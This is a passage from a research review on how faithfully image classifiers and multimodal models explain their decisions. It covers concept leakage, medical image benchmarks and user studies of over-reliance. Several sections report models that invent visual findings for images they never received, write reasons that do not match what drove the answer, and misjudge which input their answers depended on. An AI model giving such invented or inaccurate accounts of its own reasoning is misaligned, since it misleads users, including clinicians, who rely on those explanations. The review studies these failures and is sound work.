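LEAK = sum of (F_model − F_true), counting negative differences as zero / sum of (1 − F_true)

LEAK is the improvement of the model's scores over the true labels, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Suppose there are three concepts, with F_true values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and F_model values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The improvement is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4 and the largest possible improvement is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0, so LEAK is 0.4.

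| Model | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| CBM, labels from LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On CelebA, where the class is the person's gender, every model leaks, including the one with human labels. In the last two models, even the scores of concepts that have little to do with gender reveal it almost completely.

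The low LEAK values for CUB are probably due to its class-level reference labels. With enough of these labels, the species can be identified nearly perfectly, so a model's concept scores can reveal little more about it. LEAK only detects scores that reveal more about the class than the true labels do, so it misses scores that reveal the same amount without representing the stated concepts. For example, the label-free CBM has a LEAK of 0.01 on CUB, even though its concept scores classify the birds well while ranking the photographs no better than chance.

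High leakage scores are ambiguous too. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) notes that they rise in much the same way whether the concept list is incomplete or the class stage has the wrong form for the task.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues, however, that removing leakage entirely would be a mistake, because real concept lists are almost never complete. If "scales" is missing from a list of animal features, a model that uses only the list will be bad at recognising reptiles. A leaky model will get fewer animals wrong, and its explanations will be no less complete, since scales are missing from both models' explanations. Experts also leave things out when they explain a diagnosis, and their explanations are still useful.

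Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model's internal numbers meet two conditions. I(U; V | W) is how much V reveals about U to someone who already knows W. Y is the class, X is the image, C is the true concepts, and R is whatever the model stores besides its concept scores.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The extra numbers hold everything about the class that the image shows and the concepts leave out.
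- Localisation: I(Y; score of concept i | R and the other scores) ≈ I(Y; concept i | the other concepts). What a concept reveals about the class sits in its own score and not in R.

The experiment behind the argument uses only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts. A strict CBM, whose class stage was trained on the true concepts, classified 47.61% of the birds correctly. A hybrid CBM, which adds 500 unnamed numbers to the 22 concept scores, reached 73.31%. The hybrid predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model (AUC 0.937 versus 0.939). Correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further, and its training had included a penalty for wrong classifications made with all concepts set to their true values.

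It also seemed to use the concepts in the same way. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two strict models trained from different random starting points. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.01. The leaky model passes the measures that researchers normally use to call a concept model interpretable.

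The weights are weaker evidence than they look because they leave out the size of the inputs, and the unnamed numbers can be larger than the concept scores. Even small contributions from the 500 unnamed numbers can add up. If each adds 0.02 to a logit, together they add 10, twice as much as five concepts that add 1 each. The hybrid is 25.7 points more accurate than the strict model, and the 22 named concepts cannot account for that gain. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the hybrid is right where the strict model is wrong, and a list of named concepts would omit whatever made the difference.

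Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing, and that the two conditions alone cannot prevent this, because it also depends on how the class stage uses the numbers.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that caveat. It constructs cases in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired, yet correcting a concept makes the prediction worse by an arbitrarily large amount. In the brambling example, suppose snow wrongly raises "white rump" to 1, which adds 2 to the logit, and an unnamed number for snow subtracts 2, so the errors cancel. If a user corrects "white rump" to 0, the subtraction remains and the brambling logit ends up 2 too low.

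The researchers then tested hybrid CBMs on CUB with 80 lists of 50 concepts, correcting the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the penalty from the earlier paper, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had before any correction. A second penalty, on each correction that makes the model do worse, reduced this to 51.4%.

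The harm was small. At its worst, the average loss was 0.0054 above its starting value, which is like lowering the probability of the right species from 50% to 49.7%. But errors on some photographs can be larger than the average suggests, and people who use such a model will rarely correct all 50 concepts. The second penalty may not fully solve the problem, since Lai and colleagues found that a penalty for harmful corrections mostly made the model respond less to any correction.

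### Harmless or misleading

One convincing point in the defence is that a list of concepts can be incomplete without being false. An explanation that names the orange breast and acknowledges other, unnamed features is accurate if the orange breast contributed to the prediction. It becomes misleading when the effect of those unnamed features is included in a named concept's score, as when the score for "white rump" actually reflects snow in the image.

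Accuracy, concept accuracy and the size of the leak cannot distinguish the two cases. Reporting the split between named and unnamed evidence for each photograph can help, because a user who knows that the listed concepts supplied 3 of the 10 points in a logit will not mistake them for the whole reason. Blurring tests show whether a named score depends on its own feature. Photographs that break the usual pairings, such as chaffinches on snow and bramblings on grass, are a better test, because a score that tracks the rump will not change with the ground. It also helps to test corrections one or two at a time, on the concepts that users would actually check, since a model can pass when the full list is corrected but fail when only some of it is.

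The CEM on CUB does badly by these standards. Much of its class information bypasses the concept scores, and the scores barely change when the features they name disappear. The hybrid model's leakage is more plausibly harmless, because the model keeps its unnamed evidence separate from its concepts. But the case for it rests on accuracy, weights and corrections. Its concept labels were class-level, and another model trained on labels of this kind located wings on the head, so the hybrid model's 22 scores may also depend on the wrong parts of the image.

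## Multimodal models that explain their own classifications

A general multimodal model generates its explanation the same way it generates other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the explanation reflects the computation that produced the classification. Training favours explanations that resemble human writing or that human raters prefer.

An explanation written after the class can't have influenced it, but many newer models write their reasoning first, in a so-called chain of thought. This text can influence the class because the model computes each word partly from the earlier ones. However, the model can also use features of the whole image at every step, so it can write about orange plumage and still answer "brambling" because of the snow in the image.

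*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models, describes such self-explanations as unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It warns that the same model can give different answers and reasons for the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. It also warns that asking for an explanation can lower accuracy, so a model may behave differently when explaining itself than in normal use.

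### Right answers with wrong reasons

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (2024) is the best-known measurement of how often a model gives wrong reasons for right answers. Jin, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 with vision 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The model had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason its way to one of the listed answers. Nine physicians checked each part against the journal's official explanation.

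The model chose the right answer for 81.6% of the questions, compared with 77.8% for the physicians when they couldn't look anything up. But for 35.5% of its right answers, at least one part of the explanation was flawed. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. So the model gave a right answer with a sound explanation for about 53% of the questions (0.816 × 0.645).

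Only one physician graded each question in the main analysis. When a second physician regraded 34 cases, agreement on the image descriptions was moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Physicians who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws, which suggests that the other physicians missed some.

Models have since improved, but misread images were still their main source of error in a harder test from April 2026. *Medical thinking with multiple images* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 720 radiology cases with about eight images each. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, diagnosed 57.2% of them correctly. The researchers also had 202 steps of written reasoning checked, and 44 (22%) contained errors. Of these 44 steps, 34 contained a misread image and 10 contained faulty reasoning. If errors were independent, an explanation with three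 such steps would contain at least one error 53% of the time (1 − 0.78³). Errors probably cluster, so the true share is likely lower.

Yao and colleagues also gave the models written findings for each image. Findings written by experts raised the models' accuracy, while the models' own findings helped little or lowered it. This suggests that the written steps affect the answer, and that misreading an image early on can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

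Both studies measure factual correctness, which can show that a description is wrong about the picture but not what the model used instead. One likely candidate is prior expectation. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on 100 medical images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. The models averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones, while three medical students averaged 91% and 83%. The models answered "five" in 74% of cases where a hand had more than five fingers, and "two" in 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one.

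A model that reports two kidneys by default will be right about nearly every patient, and a reviewer who checks its explanations on ordinary scans will find nothing wrong. Larger models did no better on the rare images. Telling the models that rare variants were possible improved most models' results by 4 to 14 percentage points, but a large gap remained.

### Tests with the image removed

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the example of a system that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes. One explanation highlights cloudy areas of the lung, and another highlights words in the notes. Both would look reasonable even if the system had ignored the X-ray. The obvious way to test whether it used the X-ray is to remove the image and run the system again.

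Early results suggested that multimodal models relied heavily on the text accompanying an image. Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and two open models on 1,014 medical cases. The models were more accurate when the text was more informative. Even a mild hint at a wrong diagnosis sharply reduced accuracy on images that the models had classified correctly without text.

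Gu, Fu and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Readiness* (September 2025) that newer models could often answer without the image. On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without them. The researchers then selected 175 questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these with the image and 37.7% without it. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, which suggests that it had been using familiar combinations of questions and options. When asked to justify an answer it had given without the image, GPT-5 could invent visual findings.

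Another of their tests gives better evidence that the models use images. For 40 questions, the researchers swapped the picture for one that matched a different option, so the right answer changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. Gu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of brittleness, but the picture must also have changed many of GPT-5's answers. A model that ignored the pictures would give the same answer to both versions of a question and be right on at most one, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%, whereas GPT-5's add up to 135%.

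In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models 200 questions about images without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, it reported diseases far more often than normal findings.

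They also compared accuracy with and without images on six standard benchmarks. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. In the most extreme experiment, they trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A model that cannot process images can therefore write a convincing explanation of an X-ray.

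When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they left the image out without saying so. Testers who tell a model that the image is missing will therefore underestimate how much it can get from the text.

Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images. If a model gives the same answer with and without the photograph, it may have ignored the photograph, or the text and the photograph may each have been enough to produce the answer. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which labels responses "mirage-like" by comparing answers with and without the image, treats the label only as a proxy.

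Another result suggests that some answers stay the same whatever the image shows. Asadi and colleagues took a microscopy benchmark with five options per question and removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining 240 questions with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. This could happen if the model often repeated the wrong answer it had chosen from the text alone, but also if the wrong options were unusually tempting.

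Removing the whole image also can't show whether a model relied on a medical finding or on another clue in the picture, such as printed text, an annotation or a visible medical device. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*MedQA-MM*, 2026) therefore looked for such clues in six medical datasets and repaired the questions by removing the clues without changing the diagnosis or the right answer. If the model's answer changes after the repair, this suggests that it relied on the clue.

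### Reasoning that contradicts the pictures

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on a task in which general knowledge is little help. They made 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in small ways, such as a recoloured, moved or deleted object. For pairs with one difference, they asked in separate queries whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different, so a model that answered "yes" to both contradicted itself.

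| Model | Easy pairs | Medium pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 14.6% | 22.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.5% | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0% | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 23.0% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

For the three commercial models, contradictions become more common as the difference gets harder to find. Lv and colleagues think that these models fall back on guesses or language habits instead of expressing uncertainty. The two small open models at the bottom show the opposite trend, probably because they consistently miss the small differences and answer "same" both times. In another part of the benchmark, where each pair of pictures had two to five differences, MiniCPM noticed only 31% of the time that the pictures differed. A low contradiction rate can therefore mean that a model is consistently wrong.

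On the pairs with several differences, Lv and colleagues also scored how well the written reasoning matched the real differences. The best model, GLM-4.5V, detected that something had changed in 92.5% of pairs, but its reasoning scored 58.3%. GPT-4o's figures were 82.0% and 39.3%. They call the reasoning score "reasoning faithfulness", but it compares the text with the pictures, so it measures what this report calls factual correctness.

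To investigate faithfulness, they examined attention maps, which show how strongly the model weights each part of the image while writing. In some failures, the changed region got almost no attention. In others, the model attended to the right region but described the wrong change. The second pattern suggests that the explanation differs from what the model detected, but doesn't prove it because, as Agarwal points out, a region can get a lot of attention without affecting the answer.

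### What models report about missing information

A model's account of its own behaviour is easier to test when it includes a definite prediction. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (September 2026), Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models only part of the available information, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Each model had to name the film's genres, predict what it would answer if it also had the poster, and state whether the plot summary was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction.

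They did the same with driving questions, giving the models three of a car's six camera views, and with two kinds of mathematical problem, given as either text or a picture. The table gives the median over all models and both kinds of missing input.

| Task | Answers predicted to change | Answers that changed | Share of changed answers for which the model had reported insufficient information |
|---|---|---|---|
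| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| Network flow problems | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |

The gap between the first two columns is partly due to the question itself. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance that its current set of genres will stay the same after it sees the poster, and a 5% chance to each of 14 other sets. Its best single prediction is still the current set, even though the total probability of a change is 70%. The last column avoids this problem because a model can report that the plot is insufficient without knowing what the poster shows. For films, the models usually didn't report insufficient information in cases where the added poster or plot changed their answer. When they did report it, they were mostly right, since the answer then changed in 77.6% of cases.

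For the mathematical problems, however, it was reasonable to predict no change, because the text and the picture contain the same information. The answers changed anyway because the models don't process the two forms equally well, and their reports did not indicate this.

When models had both inputs, they also misreported which one would have been enough. They reported that only the plot would have produced the same answer by itself for 48.8% of films, but this was true for 25.5%. They reported needing both inputs for 14.3% of films, but actually needed both for 38.0%.

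Some of the changes come from strict scoring, which counts adding a single genre as a new answer. When the researchers treated largely overlapping sets of genres as the same answer, 62.9% of answers still changed. They ran the models without extended reasoning, but two small models gave almost the same results with it switched on. The results for the driving questions were more favourable. In 97.3% of the cases where a model's report named one set of cameras as decisive, human annotators had marked that same set as containing the evidence. So the models were good at pointing to relevant evidence, which makes an explanation plausible, but poor at predicting their own answers.

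### The case for self-explanations

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) finds that faithfulness depends heavily on the model and the dataset, and concludes that self-explanations cannot generally be trusted. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It argues that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

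They tested 18 language models on yes/no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, received one patient's description, the first model's answer, and the description of a similar patient. It then predicted the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

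gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations improved the predictor's accuracy, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Part of the gain could come from general hints about how such questions are decided. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a different model wrote for the same answer. The gain fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. The models' own explanations therefore contain some information that other models' explanations lack, but another model's explanation provides most of the benefit.

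Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not actively intervening. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

The main results come from tables of facts, such as age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, that were converted into text. Those inputs already consist of named concepts. A model that explains an image has to put the visual evidence into words first, and the medical studies found most errors at that stage, so we can't assume the positive result holds for photographs. The result also doesn't conflict with the study of missing inputs, since explanations can be helpful on average even if some are wrong about what a particular answer depended on.

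### Training an explainer on the classifier's own features

In *CAuSE*, Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tried to add the missing connection between an explanation's text and the classifier's computation. Their method explains classifiers that take an image and a text together, such as one that decides whether a meme is offensive. It leaves the classifier unchanged and feeds its internal features to GPT-2, which learns to write explanations from human examples. A copy of the classifier's final stage must then recover the original prediction from GPT-2's output.

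The method also trains the copy to match the original's answers when internal values are changed. The researchers run two inputs through both stages, transfer some internal values from one input's calculation to the other's, and train the copy to give the same altered answer as the original. If this succeeds, the same internal causes produce the answers in both stages.

To measure faithfulness, the team shifted the features just enough to change the classifier's answer and checked whether the explainer's answer changed in the same way. The score also accounts for how often the explainer produced a usable answer. To measure plausibility, they used BLEU-4, which is based on the overlap in four-word sequences between the generated explanations and human ones. The table shows the results for a dataset of questions about photographs.

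| Classifier | Faithfulness, trained on human text only | Faithfulness, CAuSE | BLEU-4, human text only | BLEU-4, CAuSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 59.1 | 60.4 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| VisualBERT | 11.4 | 40.2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| FLAVA | 41.5 | 44.9 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-VL | 18.3 | 28.7 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

CAuSE improves the faithfulness score for all four classifiers but makes the texts less like human explanations, though this loss was smaller on two of the datasets. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues see a trade-off, because a faithful explanation of a classifier that doesn't reason like a person won't sound human. In their example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a photograph showed a storm. The explainer trained only on human text mentioned the sky and clouds, while CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white".

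That explanation would be valuable if true, because it exposes a shortcut. The researchers didn't check it by giving the classifier a colour version of the photograph. Their score can't confirm it either, because it measures whether the explainer's answer matches the classifier's, so "Yes because it is windy" would score equally well.

The design also allows a form of leakage. The copy receives GPT-2's scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the whole sentence, rather than the finished sentence itself. These scores can carry information about the class that never appears in the text. The graded concept scores of a CBM have a similar problem, since they can carry more information than the concept names do.

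### Planted shortcuts

A known shortcut provides a firmer test. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label chest X-rays, paired with their reports, as normal or abnormal. They added a small hospital marker to the image in 6% of the cases, all labelled "abnormal". When the marker contradicted the rest of the evidence, the classifier followed the marker 97% of the time.

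Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), searches for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that change the predicted class. It then combines the original and edited versions in all four ways and records the log-odds of the original class, a score that is positive when the class has a probability above 50%. Suppose the results are:

| | Original text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|
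| Original image | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Edited image | −1.0 | −2.0 |

When both the image and the text have been edited, restoring only the image adds 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5, and restoring only the text adds −1.0 − (−2.0) = 1.0. Restoring both adds 5.0, which is 0.5 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is −0.5. The absolute values of the three effects sum to 6.0, of which the image accounts for 4.5 / 6.0 = 75%, the text for 17% and the interaction for 8%.

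On ordinary chest X-rays, the image's share averaged 19% and the report's 72%. When the classifier followed the marker, the image's share rose to 78%. CMA compares each case with the classifier's usual pattern and flags unusual ones for review. At one setting, it flagged every X-ray with the marker and none without it. The edits also located the marker, overlapping it by 84% (intersection over union), compared with 15% for the next best method. However, each group contained at most ten X-rays, and InterSHAP, an older method, separated the two groups equally well, though it did not locate the marker.

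CMA needs only the model's probabilities for each answer, so it can also test some commercial models. On 47 skin cases from the NEJM, the image's share for Qwen3.8 Omni Flash was 42% with short descriptions and 16% with long ones. An explanation that discussed only the skin's appearance would therefore leave out much of the basis for the answer when the description was long.

The method can miss a shortcut that the classifier uses all the time, because cases that rely on it look normal. If most of the bramblings in a collection stand on snow, a classification based on snow won't stand out. The image's share wouldn't reveal the shortcut either, since the snow and the plumage are in the same picture. Only an edit that replaces the snow and leaves the bird unchanged could show which one the classifier used.

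## What the explanations do to users' decisions

Many explanations accompany advice that a person can accept or reject. A doctor who gets the suggestion "pneumonia" and a reason for it can compare the reason with the X-ray and decide whether to accept the suggestion. The danger is over-reliance, or agreeing with an AI when it is wrong. A reason can reduce over-reliance by giving the user something to check, or increase it by making wrong advice more convincing.

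### X-rays with right and wrong advice

In 2024, Kayser and colleagues had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each. All had learned to read chest X-rays, but none were specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

Each participant judged 20 images with each of four kinds of support: the classifier's suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a text explanation, a saliency map (a heat map of the regions that mattered most to the classifier), or both. The researchers presented these as four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions. They chose the images so that 70% of the suggestions were right. The text explanations came from the kind of generator that the team had trained on radiology reports in 2022.

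Three radiologists decided by majority whether each suggestion was right, and rated the factual correctness of each explanation. For a wrong suggestion, they rated how well the explanation pointed out findings that would be relevant to the suggested diagnosis. A text that defends a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia by citing a cloudy area can therefore get a high rating if the cloudy area is really there. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations:

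| | Explanation rated less correct | Explanation rated more correct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | "Revealing": the poor explanation can alert the user to the mistake | "Misleading": true details support a false diagnosis |
| Right advice | "Confusing": errors in the explanation cast doubt on a true diagnosis | "Convincing": true details support a true diagnosis |

The participants' average accuracy over all images did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. When the AI's advice was wrong, however, they were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. In the "misleading" cases, they were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when given text than when given no explanation. Over all images, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% with the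 other kinds of support.

The overall average hides this effect because participants only had to accept or reject a suggestion. Anything that makes them agree more often raises their accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong. Suppose a text costs 7.3 points on wrong suggestions and adds 3.1 points on right ones. The overall effect then depends on how often the AI is right:

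- right 50% of the time: 0.5 × 3.1 − 0.5 × 7.3 = −2.1 points
- right 70% of the time: 0.7 × 3.1 − 0.3 × 7.3 = 0.0 points
- right 90% of the time: 0.9 × 3.1 − 0.1 × 7.3 = +2.1 points

The same text would look harmful, neutral or helpful depending on the share of suggestions that are wrong, even if its effect on users' accuracy stayed the same within each kind of suggestion. Studies have to report accuracy on wrong suggestions separately to show over-reliance.

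The results for correct advice also suggest that the text worked partly by persuasion. In the "confusing" cases, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a map because they more often accepted a correct diagnosis despite the flawed reason given for it.

Text and map together did best in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases, where the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. This may be because readers can check the text against the map and notice, for example, when the text mentions the left lung but the map highlights the right. A hospital could not limit itself to these cases, because it would need to know beforehand which suggestions were right. When the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the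 advice, participants were 4.9 points less accurate with a map alone than with no explanation. With text and map they were 3.9 points less accurate, a difference that was not quite significant.

All these figures are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and image difficulty. When Kayser and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit of combining text and map in the favourable cases remained. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

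### What users prefer

The participants liked the text best. When they ranked the four kinds of support from 1 (best) to 4, text averaged 1.85, text with a map 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and the map alone 3.11. On average, they judged the AI with the map to be 17% less accurate than the AI with the text, although both were equally accurate. The radiologists, in contrast, generally rated the maps as more correct than the texts.

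Participants spent time on the text, taking 42.8 seconds per image with it and 36.0 seconds without any explanation. They also rated text the most useful when they gave ratings image by image during the task. So neither a preference for an explanation nor the time spent on it shows that it protects people from wrong advice. These usefulness ratings measure plausibility, as do the reader ratings of the neuron pipeline.

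Users may still be right about what would help them. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), users of a bird identification app found concept lists helpful for checking the AI's answers, but some found the numbers overwhelming. Users tended to prefer boxes drawn around the relevant parts of the bird in their own photograph. The boxes show them where to look, as the map did for the clinicians, whereas a concept list only names the parts.

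### Choosing between two sparrows

The X-ray texts came from a separate generator, whereas Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a CBM's explanations in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. Their analysis of bird photographs includes 342 people recruited online. Each participant classified ten birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows, two similar North American species. The CBM was right about eight of the ten.

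The CBM used six concepts, including "white throat" and "striped chest". The screen showed a box for each concept, blue if the model had detected it and grey if it had not. CUB usually gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so the researchers checked the concepts by hand and used only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible.

One group worked without help, one received only the CBM's predicted label, one received the label and the concepts, and one could click on the boxes to change a concept and see whether the label changed. The table gives the share of birds that participants classified correctly.

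| Support | All birds | CBM right | CBM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The values marked "about" are calculations from the other two columns and could be off by several points because those columns contain rounded figures.

Both groups shown concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without help (p = .016 for fixed concepts and p = .005 for editable ones), but the group shown only the label was not. Neither group shown concepts was significantly more accurate than the label-only group, so the experiment doesn't show that adding concepts to the label improved accuracy.

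The last column suggests over-reliance here too. When the CBM was wrong, all three groups with help did worse than the group without help. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the one for fixed concepts came close (p = .058). Each participant saw only two birds that the CBM got wrong, so differences on these birds are hard to detect.

Editing looks more promising, but only 56 of the 86 people who could edit concepts ever did so. These 56 were right about 86% of the birds, significantly more than the group that saw only the label (p = .049). Across the whole editing group, participants changed 33% of the concepts that the CBM had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. They were right about 88% of the birds for which they changed at least one concept, compared with 79% of those for which they changed none.

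People who choose to click on boxes may simply be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because leaving out the people who never edited did not produce a similar improvement in a parallel study of fraudulent emails. But the researchers randomly assigned only the ability to edit, and participants chose whether to use it, so the 86% is weaker evidence than the comparison between the full groups.

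The instructions may also have helped the groups with concepts. Everyone saw three example photographs of each species, but only these groups received a description of the six features and the species each one indicates. That description could help people tell the sparrows apart even if the CBM detected nothing. Adding a group that received the description and the label, but not the coloured boxes, would show how much the explanations themselves contributed.

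### A wrong concept beside a right answer

Bogani and colleagues also studied cases where a CBM gets the species right but a concept wrong. Two of the researchers had independently checked every concept in every photograph, initially agreeing 90% of the time. The analysis covered only photographs that the CBM had classified correctly, each with zero, one or two wrong concepts, so participants could be wrong only by rejecting a correct answer.

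With fixed concepts, each additional error multiplied the odds of following the correct answer by 0.72. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 90% of people follow the correct answer when all concepts are right, the odds are 9 to 1. One wrong concept would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1, or 87%, and two would lower them to about 4.7 to 1, or 82%.

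With editable concepts, the effect nearly disappeared. The odds ratio was 1.12 in the paper's text and 1.21 in a table in its supplement (1 means no effect). One plausible reason is that people who could edit the concepts could correct a mistake and see that the CBM still gave the same answer, while the others could not tell whether the answer depended on the mistake.

The evidence for this is thin. Bogani and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, the effect as small and the sample as probably too small for the question. They also note that no photograph had more than two concept errors. The 0.72 is not significantly different from 1 (95% interval 0.32 to 1.59). Only the difference between the two groups is significant, and only barely (p = .042).

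If the effect is real, the users' caution may be sensible, because a wrong concept is evidence that the classifier has misinterpreted the photograph. Doubting the CBM's answers could only lower users' accuracy in this analysis, since all of those answers were right, but the same doubt would help when the answers are wrong.

A change in the CBM's answer after an edit is also hard to interpret because the edit replaces a graded score with an extreme yes or no, as the corrections in the robot benchmark did. The instructions did warn participants that the same set of detected concepts could lead to different answers.

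### Birdwatchers and an AI that is right half the time

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, paired correct and incorrect AI answers with correct and incorrect explanations. Their 136 participants each identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's answer and explanation. The AI identified six birds correctly and six incorrectly. In each group of six, three explanations were correct and three were incorrect. Based on a short test of bird knowledge, 83 participants were classified as experts and 53 as non-experts.

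About half of the participants received sentences from the 2016 system described in *Generating Visual Explanations*, such as one about a yellow belly, black stripes and a grey head. The researchers counted a sentence as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI named. Like class-level labels, this standard doesn't depend on what the photograph shows, so an accurate description of the bird in the photograph could count as incorrect if the AI named another species.

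Non-experts given text explanations identified 49.33% of the birds when the explanation was correct and 36.67% when it was incorrect. The paper does not report a significance test for this difference, and the figures are hard to reconcile with another of its results. When non-experts had started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to the AI's answer in 89% of cases with a correct explanation and 86% with an incorrect one. The AI classified about half of the birds correctly, so the 86% rate alone should produce an accuracy of about 43%, not 36.67%. The harm from incorrect explanations may therefore be smaller than the reported difference in accuracy.

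Expertise made a clearer difference. When participants who saw textual explanations had first answered correctly and the AI then contradicted them, non-experts kept their answer in at most 5% of cases, while experts kept theirs in 40% to 49%. When the AI was right, the correctness of the explanation also seemed to affect non-experts more than experts, but this result is borderline (p = .05).

The other participants received three similar photographs as the explanation. The photographs counted as correct if they showed the species that the AI had named. When the AI was wrong, experts kept their own right answer in 57% of cases with incorrect photographs but in only 29% with correct ones. Photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer made it more believable, much as true details did in the "misleading" X-ray cases.

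The tone of the explanation had no detectable effect. Morrison and colleagues varied it between "definitely", "might be" and a neutral wording, regardless of whether the AI was right. Many participants wanted the tone to reflect the AI's confidence, which it did not do in the experiment.

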